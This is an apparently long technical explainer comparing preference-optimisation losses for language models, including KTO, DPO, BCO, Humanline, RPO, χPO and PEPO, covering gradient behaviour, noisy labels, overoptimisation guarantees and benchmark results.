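For a response whose log-ratio differs from z0 by z, the strength of KTO's push is

λ · β · σ(βz) · σ(−βz).

KTO's push raises the probability of a good response and lowers that of a bad one. It is strongest at z = 0 and weakens equally as z rises or falls from there. The table compares it with DPO's push at β = 0.1 and λ = 1. The distance in the table is between one good response's log-ratio and z0 for KTO, and between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses for DPO.

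| Distance in nats | KTO push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.0002 | 0.100 |
| −30 | 0.0045 | 0.095 |
| −10 | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| +10 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| +30 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| +60 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Both DPO and KTO push less on examples that the policy already handles well, but they differ on examples that contradict the policy. DPO's push is close to its maximum when the policy ranks a pair wrongly by 30 nats, while KTO's push on a good response 30 nats below z0 is about a twentieth as strong.

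This helps if the label is wrong. But at the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so KTO gives correctly and incorrectly labelled examples the same, maximum gradient weight. It protects against a wrong label only if the correctly labelled examples move the policy far enough in the opposite direction.

β sets the distance at which the push fades. It falls to half its maximum at about 18 nats when β = 0.1, at 3.5 nats when β = 0.5 and at 176 nats when β = 0.01. These distances apply to whole responses, so length matters. A 400-token response reaches 30 nats when the probability of each token has changed by about 8%, while a 20-token response would need every token to become four or five times as likely. KTO therefore stops pushing on long responses after a much smaller change per token.

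If KTO is trained only on good responses, the training signal to imitate them gradually weakens, unlike the signal from CPO's imitation term. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO this way with β = 0.01, it scored almost the same as ordinary SFT on average across six benchmarks, which makes sense because the signal barely weakens at this β.

### What happens outside the data?

In the three-response example, y1 and y2 each won one comparison and y3 appeared in none. Splitting the two comparisons into single examples gives y1 one good label and one bad label, and the same for y2. With equal weights, the two losses for y1 add up to

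1 − σ( β(r − z0) ) + σ( β(r − z0) ) = 1,

whatever the policy does. The losses for y2 also add up to 1, so the total is 2 for every policy. The gradient is zero and the policy stays at the reference, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). RLHF with equal rewards would do the same, whereas CPO would eliminate y3.

DPO's gradient is also zero at that starting point, because its two opposing gradient terms cancel, so KTO's result is less of an advantage than it appears. KTO's loss is just as low for (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), the policy that almost always gives the unseen answer. If training on other prompts moved the model there through its shared parameters, the KTO loss for this prompt would not move it back.

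Unequal weights can cause such a move. With λ_U = 2 and λ_D = 1, the bad labels outweigh the good ones, so y1 and y2 both lose probability and only y3 can gain it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. But they suggest that more weight on the bad examples may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Developers who follow that advice should check which responses replace the ones they penalise.

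KTO also permits likelihood displacement, in which good responses lose probability during training. For one good and one bad response to the same prompt, the combined loss falls below its starting value whenever the good response has the higher log-ratio, even if both log-ratios are negative. But KTO's loss, unlike DPO's, depends on more than the gap between the log-ratios. If z0 = 0 and the gap is 30 nats, KTO's loss is lower when the log-ratios are +15 and −15 than when both are negative, whereas DPO's loss is the same in both cases.

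| Log-ratio, good | Log-ratio, bad | DPO loss | KTO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | −15 | 0.049 | 0.365 |
| −10 | −40 | 0.049 | 0.749 |

KTO's loss is lower when the good response has gained probability, but training does not always raise that probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the implicit rewards of good and bad responses both decline if the learning rate is too high.

### Does a rising KL divergence hold KTO back?

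Ethayarajh and colleagues give an intuition for why KTO should learn selectively. If the model raises a good response's reward by changing its behaviour everywhere, the KL divergence also rises, so the difference r − z0 stays the same and the loss does not improve. They conclude that the model has to learn exactly what makes the response good.

A smaller KL divergence would lower KTO's loss on a good response, but training doesn't push the model towards one, because KTO treats z0, its estimate of that divergence, as a constant when computing the gradient. If a good response's log-ratio and z0 both rise by 20 nats, the loss on that response and its gradient stay the same, so the next update raises the response's probability as strongly as before.

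A rising z0 can even restart training on examples that had saturated. At β = 0.1 and z0 = 0, a good response with a log-ratio of 40 nats gets a push of only 0.0018. If the policy drifts until z0 reaches 30, the same response is 10 nats above the reference point, and its push rises to 0.020. The policy's earlier drift therefore causes KTO to move it further from the reference. For good responses that training has not yet affected, the push drops from 0.025 to 0.0045, because their log-ratios are still near zero, now 30 nats below z0.

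In effect, z0 determines which examples the policy trains on. The KL penalty in RLHF instead opposes every reward by pulling the policy towards the reference policy, and the pull grows as the policy moves away.

Letting the gradient pass through z0 would not create such a penalty either. Lowering z0 reduces the loss on good examples but raises it on bad ones. With equal numbers of equally weighted good and bad examples near the reference point, the two effects would roughly cancel.

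Selective learning more plausibly comes from training on good and bad examples together. If a change would raise the probability of both kinds, their gradients oppose each other, leaving mainly the updates that separate good from bad. This would happen even without a KL term.

KTO therefore restrains training by capping the influence of each example. It doesn't directly penalise drift or account for uncertainty. A response with a single doubtful label gets the same push as one whose quality is beyond dispute if their log-ratios are equal. The cap can limit the damage from individual wrong labels, but the effects of many mildly misleading examples can still add up.

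### The theorems on noisy labels

In Proposition 4.1 of the current version of the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues state that a response's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its log-ratio moves infinitely far above or below z0, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They think this could help with real feedback, which is noisy, because an example that strongly contradicts the policy may be mislabelled.

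*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* acknowledges that an example can contradict the policy because it is correct but difficult, so KTO may ignore examples it needs to recover the true reward. To reduce this underfitting, the paper recommends a lower β and more epochs, but both changes weaken KTO's restraint. At β = 0.01, an example whose log-ratio is 30 nats from z0 still gets 98% of the maximum gradient weight.

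Theorem 4.3 concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, that a share p of labellers, more than half, prefers y_a, and that the rest prefer y_b. The best DPO policy multiplies the reference odds of y_a over y_b by

( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β).

If 60% prefer y_a and β = 0.1, this factor is about 58. When the reference policy favours y_b by more than 58 to 1, the best DPO policy still gives y_b more often, even though most people prefer y_a. By the theorem, a KTO update always raises the probability of y_a relative to y_b if λ_D = λ_U and z0 stays fixed during the update. The researchers conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes when feedback is contradictory.

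But this compares the endpoint of DPO training with the direction of a KTO update. DPO's first update from the reference policy also raises y_a relative to y_b. And DPO's endpoint is the result RLHF would give. In the South African example, the ideal RLHF policy also kept giving the answer the reference policy favoured.

The proof also implies that KTO has no stopping point, which makes it less conservative here than DPO, which stops once the odds have changed by a factor of 58. KTO's net push towards y_a weakens as the responses saturate but never reverses, so the loss for a fixed z0 is lowest when the policy always gives y_a, even if only 51% of labellers prefer it. When labellers are almost evenly split, KTO moves slowly because most of the labels cancel, but with enough training it still exaggerates the majority's preference without limit.

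Theorem 4.2 suggests that using single labels also makes KTO treat quality as absolute, so a good label means better than z0. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't affect RLHF or DPO, but with a fixed reference point it changes the value KTO's logistic function assigns to each response.

This matters when developers convert comparisons into KTO data by marking every preferred response good and every dispreferred one bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, and Hugging Face's software does it automatically. If a labeller had to choose between two false answers, KTO raises the probability of the less bad one. The researchers call their conversion naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

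### Results from 1 to 30 billion parameters

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the seven Pythia and Llama models. They trained on a mixture of three public preference datasets, and GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those used as targets for supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. The Llama models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept responses at about their original length.

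KTO did not need both responses from each preference pair. With Llama-7B, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good responses and raised λ_D to compensate, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the data. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, using only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. This model won 63.1% of its comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO with all the data.

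Human judges found a larger gain for KTO over DPO than GPT-4 did, so the gain on this dataset is not just an artefact of the automatic judge. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred the full-data KTO model's response to the target response 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time.

The most detailed results come from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The researchers changed one part of KTO at a time and measured performance on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

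| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO without a reference policy | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| KTO with value function log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

The shape of the value function made the greatest difference. With log σ, examples that contradict the policy still produce large gradients, as they do in DPO, and the scores fell to about DPO's level. With a linear value function, no example's gradient shrinks, and the BBH score collapsed. The linear version still scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer checking only chat performance would have missed the collapse.

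The reference point seems less important. Fixing z0 at zero lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. All the GSM8K scores in this experiment are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a 4-point difference could easily be chance. The 13.5-point advantage over DPO is much harder to attribute to chance.

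Early saturation may not be essential either. With β = 0.01, which delays saturation to well over a hundred nats, KTO still scored 54.0 on GSM8K and 49.8 on BBH. Some eventual limit may be enough to prevent the collapse seen with the linear function. Halving λ_D to 0.5, which gave the bad examples twice the weight of the good ones, reduced the BBH score to 30.5. This drop is consistent with probability moving to poor responses outside the data, although the researchers did not check where it went.

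All these experiments measure quality at the end of training, not as KL divergence grows, so they cannot show whether KTO peaks later than DPO or declines more slowly afterwards. A model can score higher after one epoch just because its loss suits the learning rate or the data.

### BCO restores the push on difficult examples

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed a closely related method, BCO, which keeps KTO's single labels but does not saturate as KTO does on examples that contradict the policy. BCO trains the implicit reward as a classifier's score, which should become high for good responses and low for bad ones.

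Write R_w and R_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses in a pair. Jung and colleagues prove that, for any constant δ,

−log σ(R_w − R_l) < −log σ(R_w − δ) − log σ(δ − R_l).

The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is an ordinary classification loss that scores each response separately. By lowering the right side, BCO lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss without comparing the two responses directly. The bound is tightest when δ lies halfway between R_w and R_l. BCO sets δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad examples, and smooths it over successive batches.

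At β = 0.1, BCO gives a good response 30 nats below its reference point a gradient weight of 0.095. This is about twenty times KTO's weight, and the same as DPO's on a pair misranked by that distance. Difficult examples therefore keep their influence under BCO, but so do wrongly labelled ones.

Jung and colleagues also object to KTO's rule that z0 can't be negative. Any change to the policy makes the average log-ratio of the reference policy's own samples negative. KTO with z0 = 0 pushes the log-ratios of good responses above zero and those of bad ones below it, which keeps the average near zero and, they argue, holds the policy too close to the reference. BCO's δ can fall with the average. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) also credits this shift with preserving informative gradients.

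The same property of KTO that hinders learning can also hinder likelihood displacement. Suppose the log-probability of the good response to a prompt has fallen by 10 nats and that of the bad one by 30. With z0 = 0, KTO pushes the good response up more than four times as hard as it pushes the bad one down, which tends to restore the good response's lost probability. If the rest of the data looked the same, BCO's reference point would fall to −20 nats, and BCO would push the good response up only as hard as it pushed the bad one down.

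Jung and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but generally did worse than DPO, while BCO did about as well as DPO. The researchers also used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of individual responses, and counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. On this data, BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO beat it only on the small ones.

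These results seem to conflict with the Zephyr ablations, in which a loss much like BCO's did far worse than KTO. The reference point may explain some of the difference, since the Zephyr version kept KTO's z0 instead of using BCO's. Hyperparameters may matter too. Jung and colleagues used the same ones for all methods, apart from the number of epochs, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times DPO's. The shape of the loss alone is unlikely to determine which method does better.

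### Humanline moves the reference policy

KTO leaves out the part of prospect theory that deals with probabilities. People misjudge these as well as values, giving too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to typical ones. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom helped invent KTO, argue in *Humanline* that the clipping in PPO has a similar effect, and that this helps explain why online training, on fresh samples from the policy, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset.

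Their method changes a loss such as KTO's in two ways. Every k steps, it replaces the reference policy with the policy from one step earlier. It also clips each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and +1.5 before computing the loss, so a token contributes no gradient if it is more than about 4.5 times as likely as under the reference policy, or less than 0.22 times as likely.

The moving reference weakens the restraint from KTO's saturation. When the reference policy is only one update old, log-ratios reflect a single update and seldom become large, so most examples stay close to z0, where KTO pushes the policy hardest. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move before the reference is next replaced, but the limit is then measured from the new reference. Humanline therefore restrains the speed of training more than the total distance from the original model.

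The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model choosing the good and bad responses, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.

| KTO version | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4 | 14.1 | 1,658 |
| Offline with Humanline | 22.2 | 14.7 | 1,407 |
| Online | 22.5 | 19.5 | 1,744 |
| Online with Humanline | 22.8 | 18.8 | 1,663 |

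Humanline closed nearly all of the gap between offline and online KTO in length-adjusted win rate, but the raw win rate hardly changed because the responses became shorter. When a different model, Gemma-2-9B, wrote the training responses, Humanline raised the length-adjusted win rate from 18.1% to 22.2% and the raw win rate from 15.3% to 20.3%.

The method still depends on suitable data. In a test with DPO, training on the quarter of responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability worked significantly worse than training on the rest. Replacing the reference frequently can also make training unstable. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, replacing the reference at every step made the reward collapse. Replacing it every 12 to 24 steps avoided the collapse and matched fully online training.

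## Which methods come with a proof against overoptimisation?

Three methods related to CPO and KTO have proofs that they limit overoptimisation: regularized preference optimization (RPO), χ²-preference optimization (χPO) and pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO). The papers that introduced CPO and KTO contain no such proof. Each of the three proofs compares the trained policy with any other policy whose responses the data cover well. The amount by which the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the other policy's shrinks as the number of preference comparisons grows, even if the data cover other responses poorly. Known bounds for DPO depend instead on how well the data cover every policy that training could reach.

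These proofs define the "true" reward as the one that governs labellers' choices under the Bradley–Terry model, so the guarantees cover errors in estimating that reward but not misspecification.

### RPO trains against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive RPO from a problem in which an adversary chooses the reward function:

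max over π, min over r of { η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r) }.

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed baseline policy, and L(r) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss of the reward function on the recorded comparisons. For each candidate policy, the adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline, while L(r) penalises reward functions that contradict the data. The adversary can therefore barely lower a high reward that many comparisons support, but can lower it a lot where there are few comparisons. A larger η lets the adversary depart further from the data.

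Nobody could easily train a language model on this problem as it stands, but it reduces to a familiar loss. Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a given reward function. Its best response is the ideal RLHF policy π_r from the derivation of DPO, which achieves a penalised reward of β log Z(x). It remains to minimise, over reward functions,

η · E[ β log Z(x) − r(x, y′) ] + L(r).

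As in DPO, the reward of y′ equals β log( π_r(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) + β log Z(x). Substituting this cancels Z(x), and L(r) becomes the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the result is

L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ · E[ log π(y′|x) ].

The added term is an imitation term with weight ηβ. Lowering the policy's reward relative to the baseline's is equivalent to raising the baseline's reward relative to the policy's, which in DPO means making the baseline's responses more probable.

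The proof requires the comparisons to cover the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the imitation term is the one practitioners already used. Imitating good answers from an unrelated source might also improve a model, but the guarantee could fail because the comparisons might not cover those answers.

With β = 1/√N and η also proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, the shortfall against a rival policy π is, with high probability, at most

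[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√N).

R is the range of possible rewards, and ι grows with the size of the class of reward functions. C compares the reward errors on responses from the rival and the baseline with the errors on the recorded pairs, so it is small when the data cover both kinds of response. The bound is useful for showing how the guarantee depends on these quantities, but it is too loose to give a useful number. Even with R = 3, C = 1, ι = 1 and no KL term, it takes about 33,000 comparisons to bring the bound below 3, the largest possible shortfall, and ι would be far larger than 1 for a neural network.

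The proof also assumes that the class of reward functions contains the true one. Swapping the maximum and minimum needs a further condition, which holds if the class is convex, meaning that the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in it. Linear reward functions form a convex class, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks' outputs is rarely the output of a third network of the same size. Without the swap, the bound still holds for the adversarial problem but not for the loss that developers use.

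Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and trained on UltraFeedback, the other based on Gemma and trained on a mixture of 7,000 comparisons. They set η to 0.005, so the imitation term had a weight of at most 0.005 for any β up to 1, whereas DPO's preference gradient starts with a weight of 0.05 at β = 0.1. An imitation term this small matters most late in training, when the preference gradient has shrunk.

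GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of 150 held-out comparisons for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With a standard error of about 4 points, neither result is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2, RPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 15.4% to 15.5% for Gemma. Preferred responses kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, which the researchers present as evidence of less overoptimisation. But an imitation term raises that probability directly, even if the model's new responses don't improve.

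### How far does RPO's proof carry over to CPO?

CPO has the same imitation term as RPO but no reference policy. If we treat its reference as uniform over all M possible responses up to some maximum length, the KL divergence becomes log M minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Penalising this divergence is therefore the same as rewarding entropy.

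Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove a guarantee for an objective of this kind. Their method, POWER, keeps RPO's adversary but replaces the KL penalty with a reward for weighted entropy, −Σ w(y) π(y|x) log π(y|x). If every weight w(y) is 1, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ) − ηβ log π(y_w|x).

This is CPO's loss with an imitation weight of ηβ instead of 1. CPO's loss therefore has a theoretical justification as a pessimistic method, although it was originally derived differently.

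However, the theorem doesn't cover CPO as people usually run it. The theorem sets β to 1/√N and shrinks η at the same rate, so the imitation weight falls in proportion to 1/N. With the 22,000 pairs in CPO's translation experiments, β would be about 0.007. A β of 0.1 with an imitation weight of 1 corresponds to η = 10, or to η = 0.5 if the software averages the imitation loss over 20 tokens. As η grows, the objective approaches plain imitation of the preferred responses, which limits drift but also means the model learns less from the comparisons.

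With equal weights, the bound also grows linearly with response length, which is a minor problem for single sentences and a larger one for long chat answers. Rashidinejad and Tian avoid this by setting w(y) to one divided by the response's length, which makes the dependence logarithmic. CPO does not normalise for length in this way.

The theorem also assumes that labellers choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. CPO's translation data violate this assumption because most of the training pairs were chosen using automatic metrics. Even if the theorem applied, it would only guarantee a policy that scores well on those metrics.

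### Why is a KL penalty too weak?

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the KL divergence measures the wrong kind of distance. Suppose the reference policy gives a strange response once in a million samples, and a new policy gives it 10% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence between them is about 1.06 nats, less than the 1.4 nats from picking the best of ten samples.

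Now suppose the reward model overrates the strange response by 3 points and is right about all others. On the reference policy's responses, the root-mean-square error is 0.003, so the reward model looks very accurate. On the new policy's responses, the average error is 0.3, a hundred times larger. At β = 0.1, the error adds 0.3 points of reward and the KL penalty for the change is only about 0.1, so RLHF would make the change.

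The quantity that limits this magnification is

C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], averaged over responses from π.

C(π) is an average version of the concentrability coefficient. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is e, its average error on the policy's responses is at most e · √C(π). In the example, C(π) is about 10,000, so the bound allows exactly the hundredfold increase. C(π) equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, another standard measure of the distance between distributions. A χ² penalty at β = 0.1 would subtract about 500 points from the new policy's score.

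### χPO changes DPO's logarithm

χPO adds the χ² divergence to the RLHF objective and keeps the KL divergence. Write z for the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). In DPO, a response's implicit reward is β log z. In χPO it is

β( z + log z ),

and the rest of the loss stays the same, except that the margin is clipped to twice the range of the true rewards. The extra z is the derivative of the χ² penalty, just as the logarithm comes from the KL penalty. The logarithm has to stay because a pure χ² penalty can make the best policy give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and DPO's trick of reading rewards from probabilities then fails.

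The table shows the probability ratio that each method needs to reach a given implicit reward, ignoring normalisation.

| Implicit reward | Ratio under DPO | Ratio under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5β | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| β | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5β | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10β | 22,000 | 7.9 |
| 20β | 490 million | 17 |

χPO and DPO lower the probability of poor responses at about the same rate. But when a response's reward is large, χPO raises its probability roughly in proportion to the reward, while DPO raises it exponentially. A response that the reference policy almost never produces therefore stays rare under χPO unless its estimated reward is extremely large.

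*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* illustrates the difference with a case of four responses and n comparisons. Let n = 100 and β = 0.1. The reference policy gives a decent answer half the time, a common bad answer 49% of the time, and two rare answers 0.5% each, one excellent and one worthless. The learner knows only that one of two reward functions is correct, and they differ in which rare answer they favour. About 13% of datasets contain neither rare answer, so they cannot show which function is correct. The table shows what happens if the learner picks the wrong one.

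| Response | Reference | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, worthless | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

DPO's policy earns an average true reward of 0.20, worse than the reference policy's 0.26, while χPO's earns 0.47. DPO also shows likelihood displacement here, since both answers in the data become less probable than under the reference policy.

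Doubling β to 0.2 would raise DPO's true reward to 0.42, but a larger β also makes DPO slower to adopt responses that the data support. The χPO paper proves that no choice of β solves both problems in a harder version with two prompts. With at least a fixed probability, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, whereas χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Increasing n from a hundred to a million divides 1/√n by 100 but 1/log n by only 3.

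Adding an imitation term does not help in this construction. The two rare answers are equally rare under the reference policy, so the term cannot separate the two reward functions. The construction also shows why RPO's proof requires convexity. A convex class would include the average of the two functions, which gives both rare answers a reward of 0.5. The ideal policy for that average gives the decent answer 97% of the time, and its RPO loss would be lower than that of the ideal policy for either original function. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for imitation terms without convexity, but it does not show that they fail in a real network, which can represent far more than two policies.

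### What χPO's theorem guarantees

For any rival policy π*, χPO's shortfall is, up to a constant factor, at most

A · √( C(π*)/n ) + β · C(π*) + A² / (βn).

A depends on the range of the rewards and the size of the policy class. The term β · C(π*) is the loss from caution, because a large β keeps the policy from moving even to good responses. The last term is the loss from overoptimisation, which grows as β shrinks. Setting β to A / √( C(π*) · n ) balances the two terms and makes the whole bound proportional to √( C(π*)/n ). Developers do not know C(π*) in advance, and if they instead make β proportional to 1/√n, the bound grows with C(π*) rather than with its square root.

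The theorem also allows a comparison with the reference policy, for which C is 1, so χPO should never end up much worse than its starting point when data are plentiful. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the χPO objective and that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. Unlike RPO's proof, it does not require convexity.

This statistical guarantee describes how the expected quality of the policy that exactly optimises the objective depends on the number of comparisons. It does not show that gradient descent will find this policy, or that quality will never fall during a training run. In the bound, A contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 400 when the reward range R is 3, so the bound does not give a usable sample size.

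The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, good coverage of the best policy is provably not enough for any algorithm. This is because the quality of a response then depends on how it compares with every other possible response, including those that rarely appear in the data.

### Why χPO needs data from the reference policy

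χPO treats a response as uncertain when the reference policy rarely produces it. This makes sense only if the responses in the data are samples from that policy, as the theorem assumes. Many public datasets contain answers from other models, often larger ones.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence in a toy problem with three responses. The best response made up 93% of the data, so its quality was well established, but the reference policy gave it only 0.025% of the time. χPO discounted that response's high estimated reward and chose a worse response. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO outperformed DPO.

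Rashidinejad and Tian prove a related failure for χPO when the data do not come from the reference policy. In their example, the data cover the best response well but include one comparison that a poor response wins by chance. χPO with β up to 1/3 then has at least a 10% probability of falling short of the best response by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

Their experiments with Llama-3-8B fit this account. When the starting model had generated the training responses itself, χPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 42.1% and 44.3% on two sets of prompts, compared with 40.9% and 44.2% for DPO. On existing datasets with responses from other models, χPO scored 11.1% and 13.2%, compared with 18.5% and 22.5% for DPO. The starting models also differed between these settings, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap.

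### χPO on summaries

The χPO paper compares χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation dataset, using two values of β and up to four passes through the data. The table gives win rates (%) at the end of training, with standard errors over three runs.

| Method and β | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
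| χPO, β = 0.005 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

Unlike most of the evidence on CPO and KTO, this experiment tests the effects of taking training too far. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries became nearly useless, while χPO's win rate stayed above 50%. At β = 0.05, χPO's win rate also fell by 8.5 points between one epoch and four, but DPO's fell about twice as much. The best χPO run was no better than the best DPO run, given the standard errors. On this evidence, χPO makes a bad choice of β or training length much less harmful, but it offers little to a developer who already knows when to stop DPO.

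The χ² penalty also works with a separate reward model and an algorithm such as PPO. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves a similar bound for that version, without the assumption about the range of implicit rewards.

### PEPO takes the lowest of several estimates

PEPO measures uncertainty by disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each with a loss close to DPO's. At generation time, it combines these members by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each response:

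π_out(y|x) ∝ min over members ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x) · e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

An implicit reward has no absolute zero, so the offset ζ_ℓ(x) puts the members on a common scale for each prompt. The offset is the average log-ratio that member ℓ gives to the responses in the other members' data for that prompt. Taking the lowest probability is equivalent to running RLHF with the lowest of the members' implicit rewards. That reward is unlikely to be an overestimate if the members' errors are independent.

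Here is a case with two members and three responses, using invented numbers and equal offsets.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.846 |
| y2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.077 |
| y3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.077 |

Both members give y1 a high probability, so it keeps most of it. Each member also gives a high probability to another response that the other member rates poorly, perhaps because a few labels happened to favour it, and PEPO reduces the probability of both responses. The lowest values add up to 0.65, and dividing each by this total gives the final column. A plain average would have given y2 20% and y3 22.5%.

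Nobody can compute that total for real responses, because there are too many of them. PEPO can still sample from the combined policy. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability from the member that drew it. If member 1 proposes y1, the sampler accepts it with a probability of 0.55/0.60, or 92%. It accepts y2 14% of the time and y3 always, which means it accepts 65% of member 1's proposals overall.

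When the members disagree strongly, the sampler rejects most proposals and can return responses that every member assigns a low probability. If the members' probabilities were (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the lowest probability for each of the three responses would be 0.05. The sampler would reject 85% of proposals, and PEPO would return y3 a third of the time, although both members gave it a probability of only 0.05. Errors that the members share are a more serious weakness. The members start from the same model, so they may all assign too much probability to the same kind of unfamiliar response, and taking the lowest value does not correct that.

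### What PEPO's theorem covers

PEPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the rival policy, but developers don't need to know which distribution produced the data. The theory also shifts each ensemble member's loss, which lowers win rates more when they come from few comparisons. A response that won 4 of 5 comparisons is treated as having won 4 of 7 (57%), while one that won 70 of 100 is treated as having won 70 of 102 (69%). In the experiments, Barla and colleagues replaced this shift with a constant.

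The theorem covers the tabular case, in which there are finitely many prompts and responses and each has its own parameter. Its bound on the shortfall is proportional to

√( C* · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N ),

apart from logarithmic factors. C* is the coverage coefficient of the rival policy, |X| the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible responses. With some 10^235 possible fifty-token summaries of a single post, the bound has no direct force for a language model. The required number of members also grows with the logarithm of |X| · |A|². For one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 19 members. For one prompt and every possible fifty-token summary, it requires about 3,800. The experiments used two to four.

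Barla and colleagues compare the three proofs in the tabular case, assuming C* is unknown beforehand. The table shows how the required number of comparisons grows and omits the other factors.

| Method | Growth with C* | Growth with number of responses | Data the proof requires | Beyond the tabular case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | C*⁴ | \|A\| | A baseline that the data cover | Convex classes |
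| χPO | C*² | \|A\| | Samples from the reference policy | General policy classes |
| PEPO | C* | \|A\|² | Good coverage of the rival policy | No proof |

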